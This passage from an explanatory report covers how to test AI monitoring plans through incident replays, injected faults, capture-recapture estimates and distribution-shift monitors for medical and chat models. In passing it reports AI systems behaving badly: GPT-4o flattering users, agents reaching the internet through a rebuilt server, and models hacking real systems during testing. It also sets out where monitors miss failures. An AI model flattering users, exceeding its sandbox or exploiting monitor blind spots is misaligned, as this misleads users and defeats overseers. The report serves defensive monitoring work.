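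| First trace | 5 August, in server records | Before launch, from testers | August, on bus cameras | 12 May, on an internal server |
| First alarm from a monitor | None reported | None reported | On or after 22 September | 27 June |
| People recognised the problem | Late August | 27 April | October | 20 July |
| First action | 4 September | 27 April | 5 November | 5 July, but incomplete |

In all four cases, somebody could later find an early trace of the failure, so better monitoring could have found it too. Bajaj calls this kind of blindness incidental. All four cases were of this kind partly because nobody can write a dated account of a failure that left no records.

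Three of the failures began or got worse after the operator changed something. Anthropic adjusted its servers, OpenAI updated a model and Waymo released new software. A plan can set more sensitive thresholds for a week or two after each change, which would limit the extra false alarms to those weeks. It can also show the dates of changes on the same chart as complaints. This would have helped with the complaints of 29 August, which Anthropic's staff did not at first connect with the server change.

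People outside the monitoring team also noticed problems that the monitors missed. They included Claude's users, OpenAI's expert testers, a school district and another company's security staff. A plan should therefore name someone who receives such reports and can compare them with the alerts.

A failure can also continue after the first fix. Waymo's cars kept passing buses after the update. OpenAI brought its rebuilt server online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it less than two days later. The reviewer should therefore continue the replay past the date of the fix to check whether the plan would detect that the failure had continued.

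### Hindsight and selection

Someone who knows how an incident unfolded can easily design a monitor that would have caught it. In the chat assistant's replay of the Anthropic fault, the alarm went off at 71 poor conversations a day, and with the fault at 0.8%, the average wait for an alarm was about 90 days. Lowering the threshold to 58 would cut the wait to three or four days. It would also produce a false alarm about once a week on ordinary days, when reviewers find about 50 poor conversations, and replaying the incident alone would not show this.

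Testers can make the same mistake when choosing what to measure. Sorting the grades by server worked well because Anthropic's account had already identified the servers as the cause. Before the incident, the team might just as easily have sorted them by language, country or type of customer. If it monitored 50 such groups, each with one false alarm every six months, it would get about two false alarms a week.

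Replaying a few incidents also provides little statistical evidence. If a plan catches all four incidents in a replay, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is only 0.05^(1/4), or 47%. It would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with the same confidence that it detects more than 90% of failures. Both figures assume that the incidents are a random sample of the failures the plan will face, which they are not.

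Incidents become public when someone outside notices or when a company decides to disclose them. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed only in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. Companies rarely publish accounts of failures they catch within the hour, so public records underrepresent those failures. Bajaj's figure of 53% for silent incidents has the same limitation.

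This selection can make a replay's detection rate too low or too high. Suppose an operator has 100 failures. It catches 60 quickly and never mentions them, 30 become public after a delay, and nobody discovers the other 10. A proposed plan would detect 55 of the 60, 15 of the 30 and none of the last 10, so its true detection rate is 70%. A replay of the public incidents would give 50%. If there were 60 undiscovered failures instead of 10, and the plan still detected none of them, the true rate would be 47%, but the replay would still give 50%.

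### Fixing the plan first and replaying quiet periods

The best protection against hindsight is to finalize the plan before anyone opens the incident records. The team writes down what it will measure, how it will group the results, the thresholds for an alarm and the latest acceptable date for one. It gives a dated copy to someone outside the team, who chooses the incidents by a stated rule, such as every serious incident in the past two years that involved a similar system. This prevents the team from picking incidents that its plan handles well.

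If the plan fails on an incident, the team should improve it, but they can't use the same incident to test the improved version. With 12 suitable incidents, a team could use six to develop the plan and save the other six for a final test. Famous cases, such as GPT-4o flattering its users, belong in the first group because everyone on the team already knows what happened. Complaints about an earlier version of the operator's own product may make a better final test, even if the incidents were smaller, because few people will remember the details.

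The team should also use the same thresholds to replay quiet periods, meaning stretches of normal operation without a known failure. If the plan raises no alarm in 365 quiet days, the team can be 95% confident that the long-run rate is below about three false alarms a year. The quiet periods should include ordinary software updates and busy days, which are likely to cause false alarms. They should also include the situations the monitor is meant to check. For example, a robotaxi company that replayed only the summer holidays would find few false alarms about school buses, because few school buses are running then.

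Some alarms in a quiet period may be real, so someone should investigate at least a sample before counting them as false. Evidence of a failure can go unnoticed, as when Austin's school district had footage of Waymo's cars for weeks before anyone looked at it.

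## Injecting known faults to measure the detection rate

Operators rarely have enough past incidents to estimate a detection rate by replaying them, but testers can inject as many faults as they need. However, injected faults are artificial, so monitors may detect them more easily than real ones.

### Running an injection test

Testers choose faults from the failure list, starting with severe failures that the plan is supposed to detect well. For the chat assistant's count of answers that end mid-sentence, the fault could be a setting that cuts off every answer after 300 words. Before starting, the tester writes down the latest acceptable time for an alert and what counts as a detection. The test then has five steps:

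1. Run the system without the fault and record which alerts occur anyway.
2. Switch on one fault at a time the monitoring staff don't know.
3. Confirm, without using the monitors, that the fault has changed what the system does.
4. Record every alert, its delay and whether it points to the fault.
5. Remove the fault and confirm that the system has returned to normal.

Some injections should be negative controls, such as an update that only rewords the assistant's greeting. The staff should know that tests will happen that month, but not when they will happen or what kind they will be. Someone outside the monitoring team keeps the schedule and can stop a test at once. If a real failure occurs on the day of a test, that person must also tell the staff which alerts came from the test.

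Testers can inject the fault into a copy of the system or a small part of the live service. For the diagnostic model, a copy is usually the only acceptable choice, because a false result in the live system could reach a patient. But a copy lacks real traffic and often has no on-call staff. The chat assistant's testers could instead run 1,000 scripted conversations a day from test accounts, among the million real ones, and apply the fault only to the scripted ones.

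Engineers have long broken parts of live services on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working, a practice known as chaos engineering. Netflix's Chaos Monkey, the best-known tool, shuts down servers at random. Teams limit how many users a test can affect and agree in advance when to abort it. The same precautions can be used in a monitoring test, but its aim is to check whether the fault is detected, while a service passes a chaos test if it survives the loss of a server, even if nobody notices.

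Where testers inject a fault also determines how much of the detection chain the test covers. A fake alert tests only the people who receive it. A false log entry tests the monitor as well, and a fault in the system itself also tests whether the logs record the failure.

### Failures that never reach the logs

Many software bugs have subtler effects than a crash, such as corrupted data. In *How Bad Can a Bug Get?*, Cotroneo, De Simone and colleagues (2019) injected such bugs into OpenStack, software that many companies use to run cloud services. They read 179 reports of critical bugs, kept the 113 that met their criteria, and chose the five most common types, such as a missing function call. A program inserted these bugs into the code one at a time, in 911 places. After each insertion, it ran ordinary tasks, such as creating a virtual machine and attaching storage to it, while separate checks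 tested whether each task had really succeeded.

The bugs caused a failure in only 480 of the 911 tests. In the other 431, a monitor that raised no alert would have been correct, so testers need to confirm that a fault has taken effect before they count a miss.

In 8.5% of the failures, the logs contained no serious error message. Milder warnings didn't count, because OpenStack writes many of them when nothing is wrong. A monitor that reads only serious messages could therefore detect at most 91.5% of these failures. The logs were least reliable when the user got no error message. For bugs in the networking software, the logs recorded 67% of such failures, compared with 99% of the failures where the user saw an error straight away.

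In 37.5% of the failures, the effects spread to other components of OpenStack, and in about two-thirds of those, the error message came from a component that didn't contain the bug. Testers should therefore decide beforehand whether an alert about the wrong component counts as a detection, since it may help someone find the problem or lead them to look in the wrong place.

In 7.5% of cases, new tasks still failed after Cotroneo and colleagues had switched the injected bug off, and the system recovered only after a full restart and a restored database. Injecting those bugs into a live service would have caused a real outage. The researchers caution that their percentages may over- or under-represent some kinds of failure, but the results do show that a failure can continue after the bug is removed.

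### How many faults to inject

Suppose testers inject n faults and the monitors detect all of them. They can claim a detection rate of at least d with 95% confidence if

dⁿ ≤ 0.05

because a plan with a lower rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a good result. For d = 0.95, n must be at least 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. If the testers allow one miss, the condition becomes

dⁿ + n(1 − d)dⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

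and they need 92 detections out of 93.

| Detection rate to support | Injections needed with no misses | Injections needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

These tests are hard to pass. A plan that detects 99% of failures has only a 55% chance of detecting 59 out of 59, and a 76% chance of missing no more than one of 93. The team has to choose between the two tests in advance. If it starts with 59 injections and extends the test to 93 whenever exactly one is missed, a plan that detects exactly 95% of failures will pass about 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

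The formulas also assume that each injection is an independent test. If a tester sends the chat assistant the same request for malicious code 59 times, the safety classifier will probably flag nearly all of the answers or nearly none, so the 59 requests provide little more evidence than one. The requests should vary in wording, language and length. A result for malicious code can't support a claim about privacy leaks, so a plan with 20 failure types would need 1,180 injections to show a 95% detection rate for each. Tests of logs and monitors can run automatically at that scale, but people can't investigate that many alerts, so a team could use hundreds of injections for the automatic steps and a few dozen for the whole chain, including the investigation by people.

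Alerts that would have occurred anyway can inflate the result. If a share a of the runs with a fault produce an alert, and a share b of the clean runs do too, the detection rate is approximately

d = (a − b) / (1 − b)

provided that the unrelated alerts are equally common in both. If 80% of the faulty runs and 50% of the clean runs produce an alert, the monitors have detected about 60% of the faults.

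### When a larger defect hides the faults

A test by Boston and colleagues shows why clean runs are essential. The AI auditing system they tested had a defect that made it treat every document as an invoice. The 100 injected errors covered five types, such as wrong totals and impossible dates, and four levels of difficulty. Because of this defect, one monitor raised about 46 alerts in every run, with or without an injected error. A tester who counted any alert as a detection would have reported a detection rate of 100%, although none of the alerts came from the injected errors. In the formula above, a and b are both 1, so the result is zero divided by zero. The test can't measure the detection rate until engineers repair the defect.

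The system's own checks did not help. The part that should have compared documents with one another received nothing to compare and reported a pass every time.

Boston and colleagues expect faults to disappear this completely only when the larger defect affects every input in the same way. If the system had mishandled only long documents, the monitors could still have responded to errors in short ones. A tester who sees no difference between clean and faulty runs should therefore try a wider range of inputs before concluding that the monitors are useless.

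The test setup can also cause false alerts. In all 220 runs, one monitor raised a critical alert about missing documents because the test software had counted hidden Mac files as documents. These alerts made up 220 of the 243 that the triage system sent to people. Clean runs also guard against this problem, since an alert that appears in every clean run needs an explanation before the test can continue.

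### Failures that resemble ordinary variation

Some failures only add to things that happen anyway, such as complaints or wrong answers. Health departments face this problem when they look for outbreaks in daily counts of hospital visits. They also have few real outbreaks to test their alarms on. *Equine syndromic surveillance in Colorado using veterinary laboratory testing order data* found records of only a few outbreaks of common horse diseases and none of rare ones. Researchers therefore add simulated outbreaks to real counts.

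Jackson, Baer and colleagues (2007), in *A simulation study comparing aberration detection algorithms for syndromic surveillance*, created 310 simulated outbreaks, most of them shaped like one of five historical epidemics. Each added between 5 and 50 cases over 1 to 32 days. They placed every outbreak on 183 different dates in the 2004 records of Seattle-area emergency departments, for four kinds of illness, which gave 226,920 datasets. They then ran six detection algorithms, each set to raise one alert per 100 days on the original counts.

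The best algorithm detected 54% of the outbreaks, and the other five detected between 34% and 45%. Only the best one adjusted for the day of the week and the season, which may be why it did better. An operator that receives more complaints every Monday could make the same adjustment.

Detection depended heavily on how common the illness was. The best algorithm caught 85% of outbreaks when there were normally two cases a day, but only 28% when there were 60. Sudden outbreaks were also easier to detect. When flu-like illness doubled from 35 to 70 cases on a single day, the algorithm detected it 84% of the time. When the 35 extra cases were spread over two days, the detection rate fell to between 55% and 74%. Jackson and colleagues point out that large, sudden surges are the ones a doctor would probably notice without an algorithm.

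Even these figures may overstate how well the algorithms detect slow outbreaks. An algorithm that alerts at random on 1% of days has more than a one in four chance of alerting at least once in 32 days, so some of the detections may have been luck.

*Waterborne Disease Outbreak Detection*, a French study, reports a much better result. Its algorithm found almost 90% of simulated outbreaks with few false alarms. However, the algorithm looked for a different kind of outbreak, and the researchers also simulated the background counts, basing them on real insurance data. Simulated counts may lack irregularities that make detection harder in real ones. For the chat assistant, adding simulated complaints to the real complaint record of an earlier version would be safer than simulating the whole record.

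Drug safety researchers add simulated side effects to health records in a similar way. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving reproducibility by using high-throughput observational studies with empirical calibration*, compared 17 treatments for depression. Their negative controls were 52 conditions that none of the treatments should cause, such as ingrown nails. They then added simulated cases of each condition to the records of patients on one treatment, until the condition was 1.5, 2 or 4 times as likely as before. This gave up to 156 artificial side effects of known size for each pair of treatments.

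Known side effects would have made a worse test. Few are known for any pair of drugs, and nobody knows their exact size. Doctors also try to avoid the side effects they know about, so these may hardly show in the records. An AI operator's past incidents have a similar weakness as a test, because engineers have usually fixed the cause and added a monitor for it.

Schuemie, Arshad and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Using Routinely Collected Healthcare Data*, used a quicker method. They calculated the apparent effect of a vaccine on a condition it doesn't cause, then multiplied the result by 1.5, 2 or 4. Because they added no cases to the records, this tested only the last step of the analysis. Most of the methods often raised false alarms on the negative controls, the conditions the vaccine doesn't cause. The team had planned to report how long each method took to detect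 80% of the artificial effects, but changed this to 50% because almost none reached 80% in the study period. This is acceptable in research if the team discloses it, as this one did, but if a team lowers the pass mark of a launch test after seeing the results, passing no longer shows that the monitoring plan is good enough.

### Estimating how many real failures remain

Injected faults can also help to estimate how many real ones nobody has found. The computer scientist Harlan Mills proposed this method, error seeding, at IBM in the early 1970s. Suppose testers seed 50 faults in the chat assistant's software, and the staff find 40 of them along with 12 real faults. The staff have found 80% of the seeded faults. If they have also found 80% of the real ones, then

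real faults in total ≈ 12 × 50 / 40 = 15

and three remain. With numbers this small, the estimate is rough. Finding 40 out of 50 is consistent with a detection rate anywhere from 66% to 90%, which would put the total between about 13 and 18 even before allowing for chance in the 12.

The larger risk is that the seeded faults are easier to find than the real ones, which makes the estimate of remaining faults too low. If the 12 real faults the staff found are only 40% of the total, there are 30 in total and 18 remain, rather than the estimated three. Seeds that are harder to find than real faults make the estimate too high.

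Capture-recapture needs no seeded faults. Ecologists use it to estimate animal populations: they catch and mark some fish, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. An operator can do the same with two channels that detect failures separately. Suppose that during a trial of the chat assistant, the monitors find 40 failures and user complaints reveal 30, with 12 failures appearing in both. The monitors found 12 of the 30 failures that users reported, or 40%. If they also found 40% of all failures, then

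failures in total ≈ 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The two channels together found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different failures, so both missed about 42 of the estimated 100. The estimated total depends on an overlap of only 12, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 65 to 130.

The calculation assumes that the channels work independently and that every failure has the same chance of appearing in a given channel. It also assumes that the failures are real and that staff can tell when an alert and a complaint concern the same failure.

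| What goes wrong | Estimated total |
|---|---|
| Both channels tend to find the same obvious failures | Too low |
| Neither channel can find some kinds of failure | Too low |
| The monitors cover English, and most complaints come from users of other languages | Too high |
| Staff don't notice that an alert and a complaint concern the same failure | Too high |
| Some of the 40 alerts are false | Too high |

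In AI monitoring, the estimate will often be too low, because users tend to miss the same subtle failures as monitors do. Adding another 100 failures that neither channel could find would leave the counts at 40, 30 and 12 and the estimate at 100, although the real total would be 200.

Testers can use injected faults to check whether the two channels, monitors and test users, find faults independently. Suppose the monitors detect 50% of the injected faults and test users report 70%. If the channels are independent, about 35% of the faults should appear in both. An overlap of 45% would mean that the channels tend to find the same faults, so the operator should treat the capture-recapture estimate as a minimum.

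### Are injected faults too easy to find?

The main objection to all of these tests is that a deliberate fault may be more obvious than an accidental one. *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) provides a rare direct comparison of the two, in systems that look up documents before answering a question (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG). Such a system may first rewrite the question. It then converts it into numbers for the search, retrieves passages, ranks them and writes an answer from the best ones.

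The researchers built a tool that changes the input or output of one of these steps while the system is running. It might add a wrong year to the question or remove the passages that contain the answer. Every later step then works with the faulty material, as it would after a real fault. Two language models judged whether each step had gone wrong, without knowing where the tool had made a change, and a third settled disagreements. They confirmed a fault at the intended step in only 345 of 634 injections. In many of the others, the system had worked correctly despite the change, for example by finding the right passage among misleading ones.

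The team then compared how well its own detector (RAGLog) and two general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, found faults in the logs. The test used 1,500 ordinary runs containing 670 natural faults, and 480 runs with injected faults, selected to favour injections that had taken effect. The first two columns below show the measured detection rates. The last column shows the rates for injected faults, recalculated as if those faults had been spread over the five steps in the same proportions as the natural ones.

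| | Natural faults | Injected faults | Injected faults in the natural proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGLog | 78% | 86% | 80% |
| Claude Code | 46% | 69% | 47% |
| Codex | 40% | 74% | 53% |

All three did better on injected faults than on natural ones. On injected faults, Codex seemed to catch about three-quarters of faults, but it missed 60% of the natural ones. Codex also did better than Claude Code on injected faults but worse on natural faults, so ranking the two agents by injected faults put them in the wrong order.

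The last column shows that much of the gap came from the mix of faults. About half of the natural faults were in the written answers, where all three detectors had some trouble. In the injected runs, the largest group was in the step that converts the question for the search, where a misspelled name or half a question is easy to spot. A monitoring team can make the same correction if it can roughly estimate how common each failure type will be.

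The correction works less well for individual steps. Codex found 82% of the injected faults in rewritten questions, but only 2% of the natural ones. None of the three detectors found any of the ten natural faults in the conversion step, although each found about 90% of the injected ones. Sometimes the detection rate was higher for natural faults. Claude Code found 65% of natural retrieval faults and only 42% of injected ones. Language models supplied all the labels in the test runs and no person checked them, so the exact rates are uncertain.

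Earlier research on ordinary software also gives mixed support to using artificial faults in place of real ones. Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013), in *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three systems. Up to 72% of the injected faults were poor substitutes for the bugs that remain in released software, because the developers' existing tests consistently caught these injected faults. Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, used 357 real faults from five programs. Test sets that detected more artificial faults also tended to detect more real ones, but about a quarter of the real faults had no good counterpart among the usual artificial ones.

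The antidepressant study shows how artificial effects can miss a bias. Schuemie and colleagues used their artificial side effects to correct their method, and its results then agreed with four of five findings from clinical trials. In the fifth, trials had shown that bupropion causes fewer sexual problems than some other antidepressants, but the health records suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that doctors prefer bupropion for patients who already have such problems, which the records may not show. The artificial side effects couldn't reproduce that bias because the researchers had made them from unrelated conditions such as ingrown nails.

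### Making injected faults more realistic

Natella and colleagues' result suggests dropping any injected fault caught by the tests the system must pass before release. Those faults will rarely occur in live use, so including them only raises the monitor's score.

Testers can copy the remaining faults from real incidents, as Cotroneo and colleagues did with OpenStack's bug reports. For the chat assistant, one fault could imitate the Anthropic incident by sending 0.8% of requests to servers with the wrong settings. Testers can then check the injected faults against replays of real incidents. In *Early detection of influenza outbreaks*, researchers tuned algorithms for the Washington, DC, health department on 970 datasets with simulated outbreaks, and also tried them on known outbreaks in the department's records. If a plan detects 90% of injected faults but only half of the comparable real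 incidents, its detection rate is probably closer to the lower figure.

Faults should also range from obvious to subtle. The diagnostic model normally marks 10% of scans as suspicious, and every Monday the hospital's engineer checks whether the week's share was between 8% and 12%. Suppose a fault makes the model return "clear" for some scans without examining them. If it affects every third scan, the check has about a 98% chance of raising an alarm after one week. The chance falls to about 50% if the fault affects every fifth scan, and to about 9% if it affects every tenth. A tester who tried only the largest fault would give this check a nearly perfect score, even though a fault that hides a tenth of the detectable cancers could go unnoticed for months.

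Finally, people who have not seen the monitoring plan should write some of the faults. An engineer who built a monitor knows what it checks and may unintentionally choose faults it can easily detect. Support staff, radiologists or engineers from another company are less likely to do so. If the monitors detect 95% of the faults the team wrote but 60% of those outsiders wrote, the team should use the lower figure until it can explain the difference.

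## Simulating changes in the input data

Testers can simulate a data shift, such as one caused by a new scanner, by altering old records or choosing a different mix of them, then check whether the monitors raise an alarm. They also need to know whether the shift harms the AI's performance. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of methods for detecting and correcting failing medical AI, notes that most research on detecting shifts does not assess this.

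### How a monitor detects a shift without labels

Labels often arrive late, so shift monitors don't use them. They compare a recent sample with a reference sample, such as the scans a hospital used to validate its model, and test whether the two differ by more than chance would explain. Three methods are commonly used for this comparison.

A classifier-based two-sample test trains a second model to tell reference images from recent ones. The monitor then runs this second model on images left out of its training and calculates

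t = average f(recent) − average f(reference)

where f is the second model's score for "recent". If both samples come from the same source, the second model can only guess, and t is close to zero.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares similarities. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, called its representation, and a function k gives the similarity of two such lists, from near 0 for very different ones to 1 for identical ones. Then

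MMD² = average k(reference, reference) + average k(recent, recent) − 2 × average k(reference, recent)

If the average similarity is 0.60 within the reference sample, 0.62 within the recent sample and 0.55 between the two, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If the data has not shifted, images are about as similar to the other sample as to their own, so MMD² is about zero.

The third method uses only the probabilities that the monitored model produces. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves:

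D = max |F_reference(s) − F_recent(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of scans to which the model gives a probability of s or less. Suppose the diagnostic model gives 90% of reference scans a probability of 0.5 or less, but only 80% of recent ones. D is then at least 0.10. With 500 scans in each sample, the threshold for an alarm at the 5% level is about 0.086, so the monitor raises an alarm. With 200 scans in each, the number from one day, the threshold is about 0.136 and the monitor could miss the same gap.

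For the other two methods, monitors usually find the threshold by shuffling. They pool the two samples, then repeatedly split them at random into two new groups and recalculate the statistic, perhaps 999 times. If 19 of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, the p-value is (1 + 19)/(1 + 999) = 0.02, which is low enough for an alarm at the 5% level.

These methods also work on text once a model has turned each message into numbers. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) tests whole windows of traffic this way, because each query may look ordinary on its own.

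However, no such monitor can detect a shift that changes only which answers are correct. Suppose a new law makes the chat assistant's usual answer to a tax question wrong. People ask the same question and get the same answer as before, so neither the inputs nor the outputs differ from the reference sample, and only a new label would reveal the failure.

### Which shifts the monitors detect

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, compared the three methods on 130,486 retinal images from California hospitals. They first trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Its sensitivity was 0.66 overall but ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups, so a hospital that mostly served one group could get much lower sensitivity than the overall figure. The 0.50 is imprecise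 because it comes from 261 test images, of which probably only about 45 showed the disease.

Koch and colleagues then simulated shifts by replacing the usual mix of images with a single subgroup. The classifier-based test did best overall. The table shows how many images it needed from each period, including those used to train the second model, and how long it would take to collect them from the hypothetical diagnostic model.

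| Recent sample contains only | Images needed | Detection rate | Time at 200 scans a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images too poor to interpret | 150 | 100% | Less than a day |
| Images of barely adequate quality | 1,000 | 100% | 5 days |
| Patients with other eye diseases | 1,000 | 100% | 5 days |
| Women | 30,500 | 79% | 5 months |

These shifts were extreme, since a real hospital is unlikely to stop treating male patients. When the researchers made low-quality images more common without removing the other images, detection rates fell.

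The shift in patients' sex was the hardest to detect, but it would have done little harm because the model's sensitivity was 0.66 for both women and men. The shift to patients with other eye diseases, which the test always detected, had mixed effects. Sensitivity was higher for these patients than for everyone else (0.82 compared with 0.58), but overall accuracy was lower (0.90 compared with 0.94).

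Detection also depended on how the researchers built the monitor. In one comparison, the classifier-based test detected the change in image quality every time with a large neural network but only 18% of the time with a small one. A reviewer therefore needs results for the monitor the hospital will install, since good published results for the same method may not apply to it.

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) found that monitoring a model's outputs catches different shifts than monitoring its representations. The output monitor was much better at detecting changes in how common the disease was. But it detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients. With 250 recent exams, it detected only 25% of changes in the mix of mammography scanners, while almost all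 the representation monitors detected at least 80%. With 1,000 images, a combined monitor detected more than 80% of nearly every kind of shift. Its false alarm rate stayed near the intended 5%, except on mammograms, where it was somewhat higher.

### A change that cannot affect the outputs

These experiments used real images, so the researchers could rarely be sure that a change had no effect on the model. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) built a negative control that provably does not change the outputs. They used two public chest X-ray classifiers that each turn an image into 1,024 internal numbers. A final layer multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds them up to produce 18 outputs, mostly for different diseases.

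Because there are far more internal numbers than outputs, some changes to them cancel out. In a toy model whose only output is 2h₁ + h₂, adding 1 to h₁ and subtracting 2 from h₂ leaves the output exactly the same. For a real classifier, write the final layer as

z = Wh + b

where h holds the internal numbers, W the weights, b a constant for each output and z the outputs. Testers can start from any change v and remove the part that would affect the outputs:

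v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, a form of matrix inverse that always exists. The result satisfies W × v_null = 0, so adding any multiple of v_null to h leaves every output unchanged.

Badea and colleagues set v to the direction in which the internal numbers naturally vary most. They applied the harmless change at three sizes to both classifiers, which gave six tests. No output moved by more than about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error. They also altered real X-rays with ten kinds of change, such as blur, brightness and rotation, each at three severities, which gave 30 alterations.

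Two MMD monitors then compared samples of 200 images. One used a 64-number summary of the representation, and the other used five of the outputs.

| Change | Alarms from the representation monitor | Alarms from the output monitor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Internal change that leaves all outputs the same | 100% | 0% |
| Image change, low severity | 90% | 45% |
| Image change, medium severity | 100% | 55% |
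| Image change, high severity | 100% | 55% |

Across all the image changes, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. The negative control shows that some of the representation monitor's alarms could come from changes that make no difference to any patient, so these rates alone don't establish that it is nearly twice as good. The harmless changes were not unusually large, ranking between the 60th and 97th percentiles of the image changes in MMD.

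In a later experiment with two other classifiers, the researchers shifted the outputs by a fixed amount. The output monitor raised an alarm for all four of the larger changes, while the representation monitor missed all six changes. The representation monitor also can't detect any change that doesn't affect its 64-number summary.

Seven of the 18 outputs were inactive. Their weights were practically zero, so they gave the same value for every X-ray, and a monitor on those outputs would never raise an alarm. Before launch, an engineer can check that every monitored output varies between patients.

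### Detectable, relevant and harmful changes

A change is detectable if the monitored numbers differ by more than chance would explain. It is relevant if it alters the outputs people use, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance. The negative control was detectable but irrelevant. If a disease becomes more common and the diagnostic model correctly flags more scans, the change is relevant but may do no harm. The new tax law is harmful because it makes the chat assistant's answer wrong, but it is undetectable without labels. Dolin and colleagues likewise recommend testing separately for changes in the data and declines in the model's performance.

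A change can be harmful by one measure but not by another. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, coded as 1 or 0. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with a disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Adding the same amount to every patient's output can worsen the Brier score, but it doesn't change the AUC because the patients are still ranked in the same order.

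Badea and colleagues tested whether the monitors' readings could predict how much harm a new kind of image change would do. For the Brier score, the average movement in the probabilities worked best. Its typical error was 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for guessing the average harm from the other kinds of change. The representation monitor did no better than that guess. For loss of AUC, however, the representation monitor's error was 43% smaller than the guess's, and the error from the average movement in the probabilities was 63% larger. A monitoring plan should therefore specify the harm that each monitor is supposed to reveal.

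Both classifiers missed the study's quality threshold, an AUC of 0.75, scoring 0.733 and 0.714 on X-rays from a dataset that neither had trained on. The plan didn't cover this outcome, and the researchers kept both classifiers and disclosed the decision. The negative control's result follows from the algebra, so it doesn't depend on accuracy, but the results on harm might differ for better classifiers. The control gave the same result for the two other classifiers, which had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772. However, the researchers designed the experiment with those two after the main analysis and reused the same X-rays.

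After the main analysis, they also added the version of the control that preserves all 18 outputs, since the original plan covered only five. Software made all the image changes, so the 97% and 52% are not detection rates for real changes in scanner or patients.

### Shifts in real hospitals

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital system took before and after COVID-19 arrived. A monitor that combined the images with the classifier's outputs detected the change after some delay, while the classifier's average AUC stayed about the same. The alarm may still have mattered, because the average covered 14 findings and could have hidden a decline in one of them. When the researchers simulated shifts towards patients from a single hospital, the scores for individual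 findings changed more than the averages did.

The same study found that detection depended heavily on sample size. With 500 images, the monitor never detected an increase in the share of male patients, even at 50%, the largest increase tested. With 4,000, it detected an increase of 40%. The diagnostic model would take 20 days to receive 4,000 scans.

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, studied a model that predicts deaths among hospital patients, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They tried several monitors on simulated shifts, chose one, and applied it to real shifts. At one hospital, doctors changed how often they ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. The monitor detected both changes, each of which lowered the model's AUC by 0.12 for patients with respiratory diseases.

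Two other hospitals had switched to a more sensitive version of a third test, troponin, and the monitor detected no shift. Testers could use this kind of upgrade as a realistic negative control. But the monitor used the model's outputs, so the lack of an alert suggests only that the predictions stayed similar. Testers would still need labels to confirm that the predictions were as accurate as before.

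The length of the recent sample also affected whether a shift was detected. Subasri and colleagues found no shift when they compared the whole COVID-19 period with earlier years, but with a 14-day moving window they found one in April 2020, during the first wave. A long sample can dilute a short disruption, while a short sample may contain too few patients to detect a shift. Testers should therefore simulate both brief and lasting changes.

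### Shifts in the use of language models

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied English prompts from a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They trained small language models on prompts from one period, user group or place, and tested them on prompts from another. A larger model compared each answer with one from a model trained on prompts from the new setting. The similarity score in the table is close to 1 when two sets of prompts match, and random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

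| New prompts come from | Similarity to the old prompts | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Another place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate of 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons the models lost, not a drop in accuracy. The table also shows that a similarity score can't rank shifts by how much harm they do. Prompts from another user group resembled the old ones more than prompts from a later period did, yet the models lost twice as often on them. This may be because both models in the time comparison had trained on earlier prompts, which made them more alike. The models were also much smaller than a leading public assistant, which might cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

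For the chat assistant, testers could take conversations with an earlier version and gradually raise the share from one country or group of users. Seegmiller and Preum's examples suggest other realistic changes to simulate, since later prompts tended to be longer, with more formatting instructions, and heavy users often reused templates.

The model may change as well as the prompts, especially if the operator rents it from another company. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a monitor that sends the model test prompts and compares, over time, the probabilities it assigns to the first token of its answer. In tests with known changes, the monitor could detect a single step of further training. Across hundreds of live services, it found dozens of unexplained changes.

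If a language model grades the assistant's answers, the grader can change too. *MOSS* (2026), a system for monitoring search and recommendations, keeps a history of its grader's scores for this reason. In its tests, changing the prompt or response format shifted one grader's AUC by about 0.04. The chat assistant's operator could have the grader score the same 500 old answers every week. Since the answers stay the same, a change in their scores would point to a change in the grader.

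### A test with harmful and harmless shifts

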